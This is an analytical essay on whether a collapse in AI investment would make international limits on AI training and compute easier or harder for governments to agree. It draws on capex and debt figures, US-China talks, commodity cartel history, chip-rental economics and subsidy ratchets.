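# Would an AI investment bust make international limits on AI easier or harder to reach?

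## The AI investment boom and what an international limit would require

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on compute, the computing power of very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Companies are building compute at a pace with few precedents in economic history, and many investors, central bankers and policy writers fear overbuilding. If they are right, a bust may follow, meaning a large, lasting fall in AI investment. Some of the companies that would suffer most also resist international limits on AI, which are binding agreements between states to cap or halt some AI development. People who think about such limits disagree on whether a bust would make them easier or harder to reach.

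### The boom and its financing

Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $700 billion across five of them: Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. As a share of American output, that exceeds spending on the Apollo programme or the interstate highways in their peak years. Only the Louisiana Purchase and perhaps the railways rank higher.

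The total has since risen slightly. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the companies' guidance at the end of October and got $720–740 billion, excluding Oracle: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The companies have signalled more spending for 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely that year.

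Until this year the hyperscalers could pay for most of their building out of profits. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, came to $62 billion at Fitzgerald's four companies over the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Amazon's business generated $42.4 billion of cash that quarter, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*).

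The AI investment boom relies partly on borrowing. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, counted more than $680 billion of new computing-related debt by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). (The lower figure in the title is a market estimate with different coverage.) Much of what the companies have promised to pay does not appear as debt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that seven companies have made about $3 trillion of such commitments, including more than $1 trillion in leases that have yet to begin and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contracts. For example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate legal entity for Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. That entity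 was able to borrow because Meta had committed to buy from it, and the project does not appear on Meta's balance sheet.

Another concern is circular financing, in which a supplier funds customers who spend the money on its products. The chipmaker Nvidia invests in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all put billions into OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which buys computing from them. Ramzanali worries that these deals inflate the supplier's revenue and spread trouble quickly from one firm to the next. If OpenAI struggles, it spends less with cloud companies, which then order fewer chips, and every firm that owns a piece of OpenAI marks down its stake at once. The Chinese business reporter 樊 (2026), summarizing the Federal Reserve's findings in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*, explains that chip designers also tie their finances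 to smaller firms by guaranteeing the resale value of the chips those firms pledge as collateral. If chip prices fall, the designers owe money just when their sales are falling too.

Anthropic's own disclosures illustrate how far spending commitments exceed income. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites a draft prospectus in which the company expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over the coming decade, or more than $600 billion including chip deals. A filing of 2 November raised total commitments to about $895 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales at that pace.

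None of this proves that a bust is coming. Ramzanali wrote in March that companies were investing trillions on the basis of tens of billions in revenue, but revenue has since grown very fast. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.1 billion a year before. Data centres are also scarce. MacCarthy quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand in 2028 will reach 86 gigawatts while only 68 gigawatts of capacity comes online. MacCarthy still expects the shortage to turn into a glut, as it did with railways and internet cables, and to leave idle capacity, meaning finished data centres and chips without enough paying customers.

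### What counts as a bust

People use "bust" to mean at least three things: a fall in share prices, a fall in investment, or the failure of companies or their lenders. The second meaning is the relevant one here, because investment buys the compute that an international limit would restrict.

One of these can happen without the others. AI shares fell in November 2026, for instance, only weeks after the hyperscalers had signalled higher spending for the following year. Long contracts also delay the effect of falling share prices on investment. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, which a fall in share prices does not cancel. Failures may come first among the neoclouds, the newer and often heavily indebted companies that rent out AI chips. The best known, CoreWeave, had $14 billion of debt and $5 billion of revenue in 2025. If it defaulted, a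 richer company could buy its chips and continue training models with them.

Ramzanali distinguishes two kinds of bust by how far the damage spreads. In a sectoral burst, the AI industry and its suppliers suffer most of the harm, roughly as internet companies did after 2000. Borrowing becomes more expensive for hyperscalers, so they stop building data centres, lay off staff and cut research, and the neoclouds and construction firms that depend on their orders fail. In an economy-wide crash, the losses reach lenders, who then stop lending to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Households' savings shrink and they spend less, so more firms fail.

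Ramzanali thinks an economy-wide crash is possible because seven technology companies make up 35% of the American stock market, and because pension funds and insurers supply much of the "private" credit behind the data centres. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has since found that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies and vehicles involved. That makes such a crash harder to dismiss, but the total is not a forecast of losses, since it includes exposure to utilities and to technology giants that could probably repay.

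The distinction matters politically because an economy-wide crash is much more likely to bring a rescue, meaning government action to stop companies or their lenders from failing, through money, guarantees, orders or political intervention. In *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, December 2025), Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, expected the Federal Reserve to respond by pouring cash into the financial system, as it did after 2008.

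### Proposed limits and the state of talks

An international limit on AI has to apply to something governments can count, and compute is the obvious candidate. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on chips that very few factories can make. Some proposals would therefore cap training compute by having states agree that nobody under their jurisdiction will train a model with more than a fixed number of operations. A cap would be hard to enforce if governments didn't know where the chips were, so its advocates usually also propose registers of chip owners, rules on where large clusters can be located, and inspections. The most ambitious proposals would halt the development of superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially every intellectual task.

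The most detailed proposal for an international limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twenty times that threshold, so the agreement would stop work at the frontier. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) asks states to prevent superintelligence for twenty years while they build institutions to govern it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public appeal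 with no treaty text, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

The United States and China would both have to agree, since their companies train nearly all of the most capable models and neither country would stop alone. Controlling chips would involve a few more governments, because Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. American controls on chip exports to China are not an international limit, since Washington imposes them alone to keep its lead.

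Talks between the United States and China have moved quickly in 2026, though from a low base. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also used different names for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", President Donald Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped for a channel to notify each other of risks and for exchanges on how to test large models, according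 to *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), from the Chinese-language outlet Phoenix (凤凰网).

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. The firmest result was an understanding, described by Bessent, that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its chip controls again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December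 at the G20 summit in Miami.

U.S. and Chinese leaders have discussed AI risk since at least November 2023, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on it. A year later they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments have not agreed to cap training, count chips or halt any line of research. The Shenzhen understanding restricts how armed forces use AI but not what companies build.

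### Policy windows and the acceptance test

The usual explanation of why a financial event could affect the prospects for an international limit draws on the political scientist John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he asked why Washington suddenly takes up some ideas after ignoring them for years. He found that three processes unfold more or less independently: officials come to recognise some condition as a problem; specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them; and the political mood shifts with elections, changes of personnel or swings in public opinion. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide, a window opens in which governments can adopt a policy that was politically out of reach. Windows close quickly, so a proposal usually has to be drafted in advance to be adopted. Ramzanali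 applies the same logic in urging Congress to debate its response to an AI crash before the crash happens.

For Kingdon's account to apply, the problem that officials recognise has to be one that the proposal solves, but a financial crash might draw their attention to reckless lending without making them more concerned about superintelligence. Kingdon also studied a single national government, whereas an international limit needs policy windows in several countries to overlap for long enough to negotiate and ratify an agreement.

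A rule of thumb, the acceptance test, makes the second requirement more exact. A government accepts a limit when

q × B > C + L

B is the harm that the government believes the limit would avoid, whether or not that belief is right. q is the government's confidence, from 0 to 1, that rivals will comply. C is the income and national advantage that the country gives up. L is the political cost of overriding those who object, and it grows with the size of the industry's constituency, the people whose income or jobs depend on AI and who defend it politically.

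As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government sets B at 100 and q at 0.6, so the left side is 60. If C is 45 and L is 25, the right side is 70 and the government refuses. If a bust then shrinks the industry, lowering C to 35 and L to 15, the right side drops to 50 and the government accepts. But if the bust also persuades officials that AI was mostly hype, B might fall to 75. The left side would then be 45, and the government would refuse even though the right side had fallen from 70 to 50.

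Every essential state has to pass the test at the same time. A bust that lowers C and L in the United States is not enough if China's costs stay where they were. The tests are also connected, because Washington's q is largely a judgement about whether Beijing finds compliance worth its own costs, and Beijing's q is largely the same judgement about Washington. The formula simplifies by treating a limit that rivals break as worthless, although a country that slows down alone may still avoid some accidents. It also holds C fixed, although a country loses more when its rival cheats.

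People who expect a bust to make international limits easier to reach focus mainly on what governments would give up by accepting one. They expect a bust to leave AI companies with less money and political influence, and governments with less income and prestige at stake. They think a limit that seemed too great a sacrifice during the boom would then become acceptable.

Others expect the opposite. Idle data centres would make compute cheap and plentiful, governments that had rescued the industry would have a stake in its recovery, and officials and voters would stop worrying about a technology that seemed disappointing. On this view, a bust lowers B and may also raise C and L.

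## The argument that a bust would make limits easier

The hopeful argument is that a bust would lower both terms on the right-hand side of the acceptance test, L (the political loss) and C (what the country gives up).

### Fewer defenders

AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on politics, and a bust would leave them with less to give. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a network of American political committees that can raise unlimited sums. According to Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026*, the backers hope to repeat what a similar network, Fairshake, did for cryptocurrency, and get what they want from Congress through spending.

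A bust would also leave the AI industry with fewer supporters. In a boom, many of an industry's defenders are people who expect to benefit later, such as residents of a town promised construction jobs and tax revenue from a data centre. If the company cancels the project, they have little reason to keep defending the industry. Anger at wasted money might also make legislators who had feared crossing the industry afraid of being seen on its side. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, expects a market correction to help everyone who lost earlier fights over AI policy, including environmentalists, copyright advocates and trade unions. Leicht worries about this because the correction would also hurt the credibility of people who warn of catastrophic risks.

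The cryptocurrency bust is a precedent that weakens this argument. Prices collapsed in 2022, and the exchange FTX, whose founder was a leading political donor, failed that November. Yet Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $100 million in the 2024 elections. Prices had recovered by then, and the surviving companies had learned how much they could lose from hostile regulation. If AI followed the same course, L would fall for only a year or two, leaving little time to negotiate a treaty.

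### Profits already written off

A limit costs a country only what it would have had without the limit. Suppose investors expect AI companies to make $1 trillion a year in profit, and a cap on training would halve that. The cap would cost $500 billion a year. If a bust had already lowered expected profits to $400 billion, the same cap would cost $200 billion a year. The $600 billion lost in the bust would be gone with or without the cap.

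In May 2026 a private investor published a model of what a pause would cost shareholders, partly to predict how strongly people would oppose one. The modelled pause is international, starts in 2028, lasts two years and slows AI progress to a fifth of its normal pace. In the central case the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, immediately loses 27.8% of its value, or about $20 trillion. AI developers lose 69%, chipmakers 56% and hyperscalers 34%, while companies outside AI lose 12%. After a year the index is still down 17.6%.

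The length of the pause has little effect on the initial fall in this model, which is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause. Investors' beliefs about AI matter much more. If they think AI is one technology among several, and that most of its value comes from models that already exist, the fall is 18.9%. If they think AI is the main source of economic growth and needs ever larger training runs, the fall is 35.9%. A bust would probably move investors from the second view towards the first.

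A bust would also leave less value to lose in a pause. The model starts with AI-related companies worth $37 trillion and assumes that this price is not a bubble. In the model, they lose $15.8 trillion when the pause begins. If a bust had already halved their value and the pause then removed the same proportion as in the model, they would lose $7.9 trillion.

These estimates depend on bold assumptions, such as markets expecting economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040. They also cover only part of C, because share prices do not measure the military value of leading in AI. A bust would reduce that value only if defence officials also lost faith in the technology.

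Markets have reacted to the prospect of limits much weaker than international limits on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after voters in the November midterm elections backed limits on data centres, though other news may have contributed to the fall. The timing also counts against the argument that a bust would make limits easier, because voters turned against data centres during the boom.

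A bust might have to lower both C and L to change the outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that q is 0.6, B is 100, C is 50 and L is 30. The left side is then 60 and the right side is 80, so the government refuses the limit. If a bust cuts C to 30 and L to 20, the right side falls to 50 and the government accepts. If only L fell, the right side would be 70, and if only C fell, it would be 60. The government would refuse in both cases because the left side has to be larger than the right.

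### Remmelt Ellen's case for preparing

*If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (Remmelt, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the hopeful view. In it, Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, asked readers what they would do if investment dropped massively, the public turned against AI and politicians stopped listening to the industry's lobbyists. A commenter called huw suggested using the lull to secure controls on large models and international treaties. Ellen's own proposals were domestic and included premarket approval, with independent auditors vetting safety tests, and later compute limits, worker protections and product liability.

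The main argument followed in April 2025, when *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025) claimed that a crash would leave AI companies short of money and their executives too distracted to resist coordinated efforts to restrict the companies. It also predicted that journalists would turn on the companies and that the public would be outraged at the wasted money and the harm done.

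Remmelt thought that AI safety campaigners were badly placed to use this opportunity. Many had taken jobs inside institutions as advisers and based their advice on the assumption that AI would soon be very powerful, which people would ridicule after a crash. Lasting reform would need agreement among civic groups that often oppose each other, and perhaps civil disobedience. Remmelt thought the campaigners had little experience with either, and proposed funding a separate movement.

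Many people who want limits expect a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to frighten governments, to create the window. Remmelt gives four reasons for preferring a crash:

- Nobody knows when or how an accident will happen.
- An accident that convinced governments would probably involve models that could already have huge effects, which would make it harder to prepare for what came next.
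- An industry with such capable models could still find money and political support to build supposedly safer versions.
- Governments do not reliably act after a near-disaster. Remmelt's example is research that makes viruses more dangerous, which has continued despite suspicions that it caused a catastrophe.

Remmelt would also rather not wait until many people might die.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and a co-author also doubt that an accident will come in time, but argue that widespread job losses could instead mobilise labour movements around the world behind a ban on risky AI development. Job losses on that scale would occur because AI was working well, so officials would have less reason to doubt its power than they would after a crash.

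Remmelt leaves most of the mechanism unexplained. Seth Herd, replying to the April post, complained that it did not explain how anyone might take advantage of a crash. Remmelt answered that experienced organisers had a plan and that a summary should be ready in about a month. By November 2025 the series, *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (Remmelt, 2025), contained three posts, none of which set out the plan. In the third, Remmelt mostly asked readers to fund groups that already campaign against AI companies. A single government could also adopt Remmelt's proposed restrictions alone, and Remmelt does not explain how public anger in the United States would produce an agreement with China.

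Remmelt's forecasts raise a further problem. In August 2024 Remmelt saw at least an 80% chance that AI investment and AI shares would fall sharply within five years and stay down for at least three months. The estimate rose to 90% that October, fell to 40% by February 2025 and returned to 70% in March. Remmelt attributed the fall to the influence that technology executives had gained over the Trump administration. But if influential companies can get help before they crash, a crash is most likely when they have already lost their influence, so it would be less responsible for any limits that followed.

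In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Remmelt bet $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. To win, Remmelt needed two of three outcomes: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. Remmelt has almost certainly lost, since Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The terms were a compromise, because Remmelt thought investment was more likely to collapse than subscriptions. But in that kind of bust, the businesses that had come to depend on AI would still be there to defend it.

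### Whether the companies would be weak enough

Several readers of the April post doubted that a crash would weaken the companies that matter. Mitchell Porter pointed out that Google has "oceans of money", that Microsoft and Amazon could bail out OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Elon Musk could do the same for his company xAI. Knight Lee expected larger companies to buy the failed labs and people to go on using AI under whichever brand was most popular. Lee thought only investors would be outraged, and that they were too used to losing bets and too interested in money to campaign.

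Remmelt agreed that a failing OpenAI would probably shrink or find a buyer, but expected the failure to spread. Most AI companies were losing money and depended on investors believing in future returns, and a collapse at the industry leader would weaken that belief across the industry. Remmelt expected outrage from people who already resented AI, such as artists, privacy advocates, families targeted by deepfakes, environmentalists and some Christians. Lee was partly persuaded and put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%.

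Vladimir Nesov pointed out that AI companies can cut their spending on training and research at short notice, while data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. A slowdown would therefore mostly hurt cloud companies, and AI companies would benefit from cheaper compute. Remmelt admitted he had forgotten this. He accepted that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to wait out a slump, and that a crash would not deter them without a political movement as well.

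On another forum, Karthik Tadepalli argued that the American government would prop up the companies. Remmelt disagreed, but was open to reconsidering if the government offered support on the scale of the CHIPS Act, the $280 billion law passed in 2022 that subsidises American chipmaking.

Porter's objection is somewhat weaker now than in April 2025. Free cash flow has turned negative at Amazon, Google and Meta, so rich patrons have less to spare. But these companies still have very profitable businesses outside AI. If a bust bankrupted CoreWeave and left Microsoft in control of OpenAI, it would leave fewer, richer companies with long experience of lobbying. L could then fall much less than investment, unless those companies lost interest in fighting limits.

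### When producers want limits

Companies in some industries have asked for limits during a glut, because restricting output raises prices. In the 1930s governments ran international schemes to limit the output of several commodities. The League of Nations' *Committee for the Study of the Problem of Raw Materials* (1937) found that regulation schemes had "invariably" followed a build-up of unmanageable stocks and a collapse in prices.

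Tin is the clearest success. The price began to fall in 1929, and a voluntary scheme won over only two of Bolivia's mining groups. Governments took over early in 1931. Bolivia, Malaya, Nigeria and the Dutch East Indies each received a standard tonnage, and a committee regularly set the percentage of it they could export. *Bolivia and the International Tin Cartel, 1931–1941* (Hillman, 1988) found that by 1934 the cartel had restored real prices and incomes to roughly the levels of the mid-1920s boom. Bolivian export quotas sold for £100 a ton, about half the value of the metal.

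Even so, the price collapse divided tin producers, and governments sided with those who wanted to restrict output, overruling those who objected. Many mining companies in Malaya, the largest producer, fought the scheme. Hillman (1988), in *Malaya and the International Tin Cartel*, records that one of them challenged it in court. Britain's Colonial Office, which governed Malaya, promoted it anyway.

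Rubber followed a similar course. *The Most Modern Way*, a paper on Malayan rubber in the Depression, reports that at the bottom of the slump fewer than 15% of British-financed rubber companies made a profit and 80% were selling below cost. In 1934 the British, Dutch and French empires agreed to control exports. Time magazine reported that the scheme covered 98% of the world's producers and limited new planting as well as sales. The planting limit is the closest of these precedents to a cap on new data centres, because it restricted future capacity.

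Wide coverage mattered because Britain had already tried restricting rubber from its own colonies, starting in November 1922. According to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, speculators drove the price up to 1 shilling and 7 pence a pound within three months, but it was as low as 1 shilling in late 1924. Higher prices also encouraged growers elsewhere to produce more, and Britain gave up in 1928.

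The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets* finds the same weakness across a century of commodity agreements, nearly all of which eventually collapsed as outsiders expanded production, members cheated or demand moved elsewhere. The World Bank counts the tin quotas of the 1930s among the failures because it judges agreements by whether they stabilised prices. Hillman's evidence is more relevant to whether a glut can bring governments to sign an agreement, and it suggests that a glut can.

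A collapse in oil prices in 2020 quickly pushed rival producers to agree on limits. In early March, Saudi Arabia and Russia failed to agree on production cuts and began a price war, just as the pandemic was destroying demand for oil. About five weeks later, on 12 April, OPEC+, the group of exporters they lead, agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, about a tenth of world supply. President Trump, a longtime critic of OPEC, pushed for the deal because low prices were ruining American oil companies. However, Saudi Arabia and Russia had already been setting quotas together for years through OPEC+, and the United States and China have no similar organisation for AI.

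### Would AI companies want the same?

AI companies competing on price after a bust would have a similar motive to restrict output. American antitrust law would stop them from agreeing to do so among themselves, so governments would have to impose the limit, as they did with tin. But tin quotas restricted the product that mining companies sold, whereas a cap on training compute restricts the development of new models and leaves companies free to sell the ones they have.

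Different companies would therefore want different limits. A cap on training might suit the leading developer, which would save the cost of its next model and worry less about being overtaken. It would hurt neoclouds, which would lose customers who rent chips for training. A cap on new data centres should help neoclouds by making their existing chips scarcer, but developers would pay more for compute. Either cap would hurt chipmakers.

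Share prices in the week of the November midterms offer a rough test of how investors view limits. In *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) noted that the vote had made limits on new data centres more likely. Yet Amazon's shares rose 7.9% that week, Alphabet's 2.1% and Microsoft's 1.7%. Baker argues that the race to build was forcing these very profitable companies to borrow huge sums, so investors may have been relieved that someone might stop them. Shares in Oracle, which has no comparable business outside AI, fell 11.2%.

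Neocloud shares fell, contrary to what the comparison with tin would predict. CoreWeave lost 15.4% and Nebius 16%, although a limit on new building should make the data centres they own more valuable. Investors seem to have cared more about the growth these companies would lose. Baker admits that this reading may assume markets are more rational than they are, and a single week of prices is weak evidence. If the reading is right, the hyperscalers have less reason to fight limits on construction than their spending plans suggest, though they might still oppose a cap on training.

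Companies may also prefer rules that restrict only their competitors. Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* advises AI companies to promote standards that their own products meet and, ideally, no one else's do. A company that took this advice would support regulation but oppose any cap that applied to itself.

Support based on prices would probably be temporary as well. OPEC+ planned from the start to relax its cuts in stages over two years. Tin restrictions lasted longer. The committee was still holding exports to 80% of standard tonnages in the spring of 1940, when Britain was at war and needed the metal. But the proposed AI agreements would have to last through a recovery in demand, when a company that had accepted a cap to survive a glut would have the most to gain from ending the cap.

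## The argument that a bust would make limits harder

Pessimists doubt that a bust would produce even a temporary cap. They expect compute to become cheap, indebted owners to fight limits harder, and officials to lose interest in the dangers of AI.

### Why chips keep running after a crash

The owner of an AI chip has already paid for it, so the purchase price doesn't affect whether to keep it running. As long as the rent is higher than the running cost, which is mainly power and hosting, the owner loses less by renting the chip out than by switching it off, even if the rent will never repay the purchase.

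An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, works for 35,000 hours (about four years without a break), and costs $0.40 an hour to run. The purchase comes to $0.86 an hour, so the total is $1.26. These figures roughly fit Nvidia's H100, an older chip that companies still use for training. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found it on sale for $25,000–35,000 in July. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual rental deals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

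At a rent of $2.50 an hour, the owner makes $1.24 an hour after all costs and has good reason to buy more chips. If the rent drops to $0.60, a new chip would lose $0.66 an hour, so building stops. But an existing chip still earns $0.20 an hour more than it costs to run, so the owner keeps renting it out. The chip stays in use even if the owner goes bankrupt. Over a full working life, $0.20 an hour adds up to $7,000, so somebody will pay up to about that much for a nearly new chip and run it, while the original owner and lenders take the loss. For the same reason, unused fibre-optic cable outlived many of the telecoms companies that laid it.

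Lower rents would benefit anyone who wants to train a model. A training run of 10 million chip-hours would cost $6 million at the new rent, down from $25 million at the old one. On H100s, a run of that size performs roughly 10²⁵ operations, about ten times the threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. A run at the threshold would cost about $600,000 after the crash, down from $2.5 million. Developers would have less money too, but a developer could buy less compute than in the boom only if its budget shrank by more than 76%.

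Vladimir Nesov's reply to Remmelt is an informal version of this argument. Nesov thought the overall effect on developers might be neutral, and that losing the support of the technology giants that fund them was a greater risk. Remmelt expected rents for chips to fall to little more than the cost of energy and operations, and to stay low for at least the three years the chips would last.

Remmelt also worried that once investors stopped pressing for new products, the remaining researchers would be free to use the cheap compute to follow their own curiosity, and might invent designs that need less compute and data. Such designs would weaken a cap on training compute in particular, because developers could build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

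### What chip rents did in 2026

Rental companies have already behaved roughly in line with the running-cost rule. Before late 2025 they had plenty of spare chips and competed on price to keep them in use, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Demand then overtook supply, and the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

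Chip rents can stay high even when AI shares fall. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% of their value between 6 October and 20 November. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents had nevertheless risen over the year, while the price of AI output fell. A developer hoping for cheap compute would have gained little from the fall in share prices alone.

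A surplus began to appear in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reported that SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, had cut the price of small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by 20–35%. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips, and SpaceX offered those to new customers at about $5 an hour, some 23% below the market rate. AI start-ups have also been trying to rent out spare servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

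These prices are still many times the running cost in the example, so rents are far above $0.60. Even after the recent declines, one of the Blackwell chips rented for 48% more than in late August.

If a bust leaves a glut of compute, newcomers may benefit first. According to SemiAnalysis, the leading AI developers rent most of their compute on four- or five-year contracts. They would keep paying boom prices until those contracts ended or they renegotiated them. A start-up without a contract could rent at the lower price immediately, and governments would probably know less about what it was training.

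### Limits on building and limits on use

Cheap compute would affect some limits more than others. During a glut, governments could easily agree not to build new data centres, since hardly anyone would want to. But such a limit would still allow training on existing chips. A cap on training compute would restrict those chips, so their owners would have a strong motive to oppose it. An owner who charges $0.60 and spends $0.40 would lose the whole margin if a cap drove away enough customers to lower the rent by another third.

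A training cap would also be harder to enforce if more people could afford a forbidden run, or if owners sold their surplus chips abroad. That would lower q, a government's confidence that its rivals will comply. In the previous section's invented example, a bust cut C to 30 and L to 20, and the government accepted the limit because 60 exceeded 50. If cheap compute then lowered q from 0.6 to 0.5, the left side would drop to 50 and no longer exceed the right, so the government would refuse.

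However, a bust makes compute cheaper without adding any chips. In June the bank JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. If a bust halved shipments in 2027, the world would have nearly 12 million fewer chips than if the boom had continued. For people who fear the largest training runs, that reduction probably matters more than the lower price of renting the remaining chips.

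Existing chips also wear out. If governments agreed during a slump to limit building, the limit would have little effect at first. Four years later, much of the old stock would be worn out or obsolete, and the limit could severely restrict AI development if it had survived the recovery.

### Why struggling companies may fight harder

A company that owes more than it is worth has an unusual incentive to take risks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a neocloud owes $10 billion. If it accepts a limit on AI, its data centres will earn a safe $8 billion, all for its lenders. If it defeats the limit and bets on a new boom, it has a one-in-five chance of earning $15 billion and a four-in-five chance of earning $4 billion. The bet is worth $6.2 billion on average, less than the safe option. But the shareholders get nothing from the safe option and keep $5 billion if the bet succeeds, so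 they prefer to bet.

Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and it depends on how much the company owes. If it owed only $3 billion, its shareholders would accept the limit, because they would keep $5 billion by accepting it and an average of $3.2 billion by fighting it.

Neoclouds are therefore more likely to gamble than hyperscalers, whose other businesses would still be valuable. The gamble may also be short, because lenders gain influence over a company once it defaults, and they would rather have the safe $8 billion. Some indebted owners might even bet on a limit, if they expected a ban on new data centres to raise their rents.

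Indebted companies may have little money for lobbying, but they can point to the employees who will lose their jobs if they fail. Those employees know what they stand to lose, and so does their legislator. A thriving company can only warn that a limit would prevent it from hiring, and the people it might have hired can't tell that they would be affected. Companies in a shrinking industry also have more to gain from government help, because few new competitors will enter the market to share it.

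### The fisheries ratchet

Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters (1993), in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation*, describe how this happens in fishing. A run of good years encourages companies to buy more boats and build more processing plants. When catches return to normal, the fleet is too large to be profitable, and the industry asks the government for help. Large investments and many jobs are at stake, so the government provides subsidies. The subsidies may be intended as temporary, but they keep the extra boats at sea, and overfishing continues.

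Ludwig and colleagues call this a ratchet, because nothing restrains investment in good years and political pressure prevents cuts in bad ones. The industry eventually depends on subsidies and still catches too many fish. They describe similar behaviour in forestry, where governments have subsidised exports of timber products to delay the unemployment that follows when local trees run out.

An AI bust could likewise lead governments to offer cheap loans or public contracts, which would keep data centres open and developers training models in them. Officials who had approved the money would want the industry to recover, much as governments that rescued banks in 2008 needed those banks to recover. In the invented example, if C still falls to 30 but threatened jobs raise L from 30 to 35, the right side is 65 and the left side is 60. The government then refuses a limit that it would have accepted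 if L had fallen to 20.

The fisheries article is more useful for explaining this danger than for showing how often it occurs. It is a short policy essay that describes the ratchet in general terms and doesn't compare subsidized industries with unsubsidized ones.

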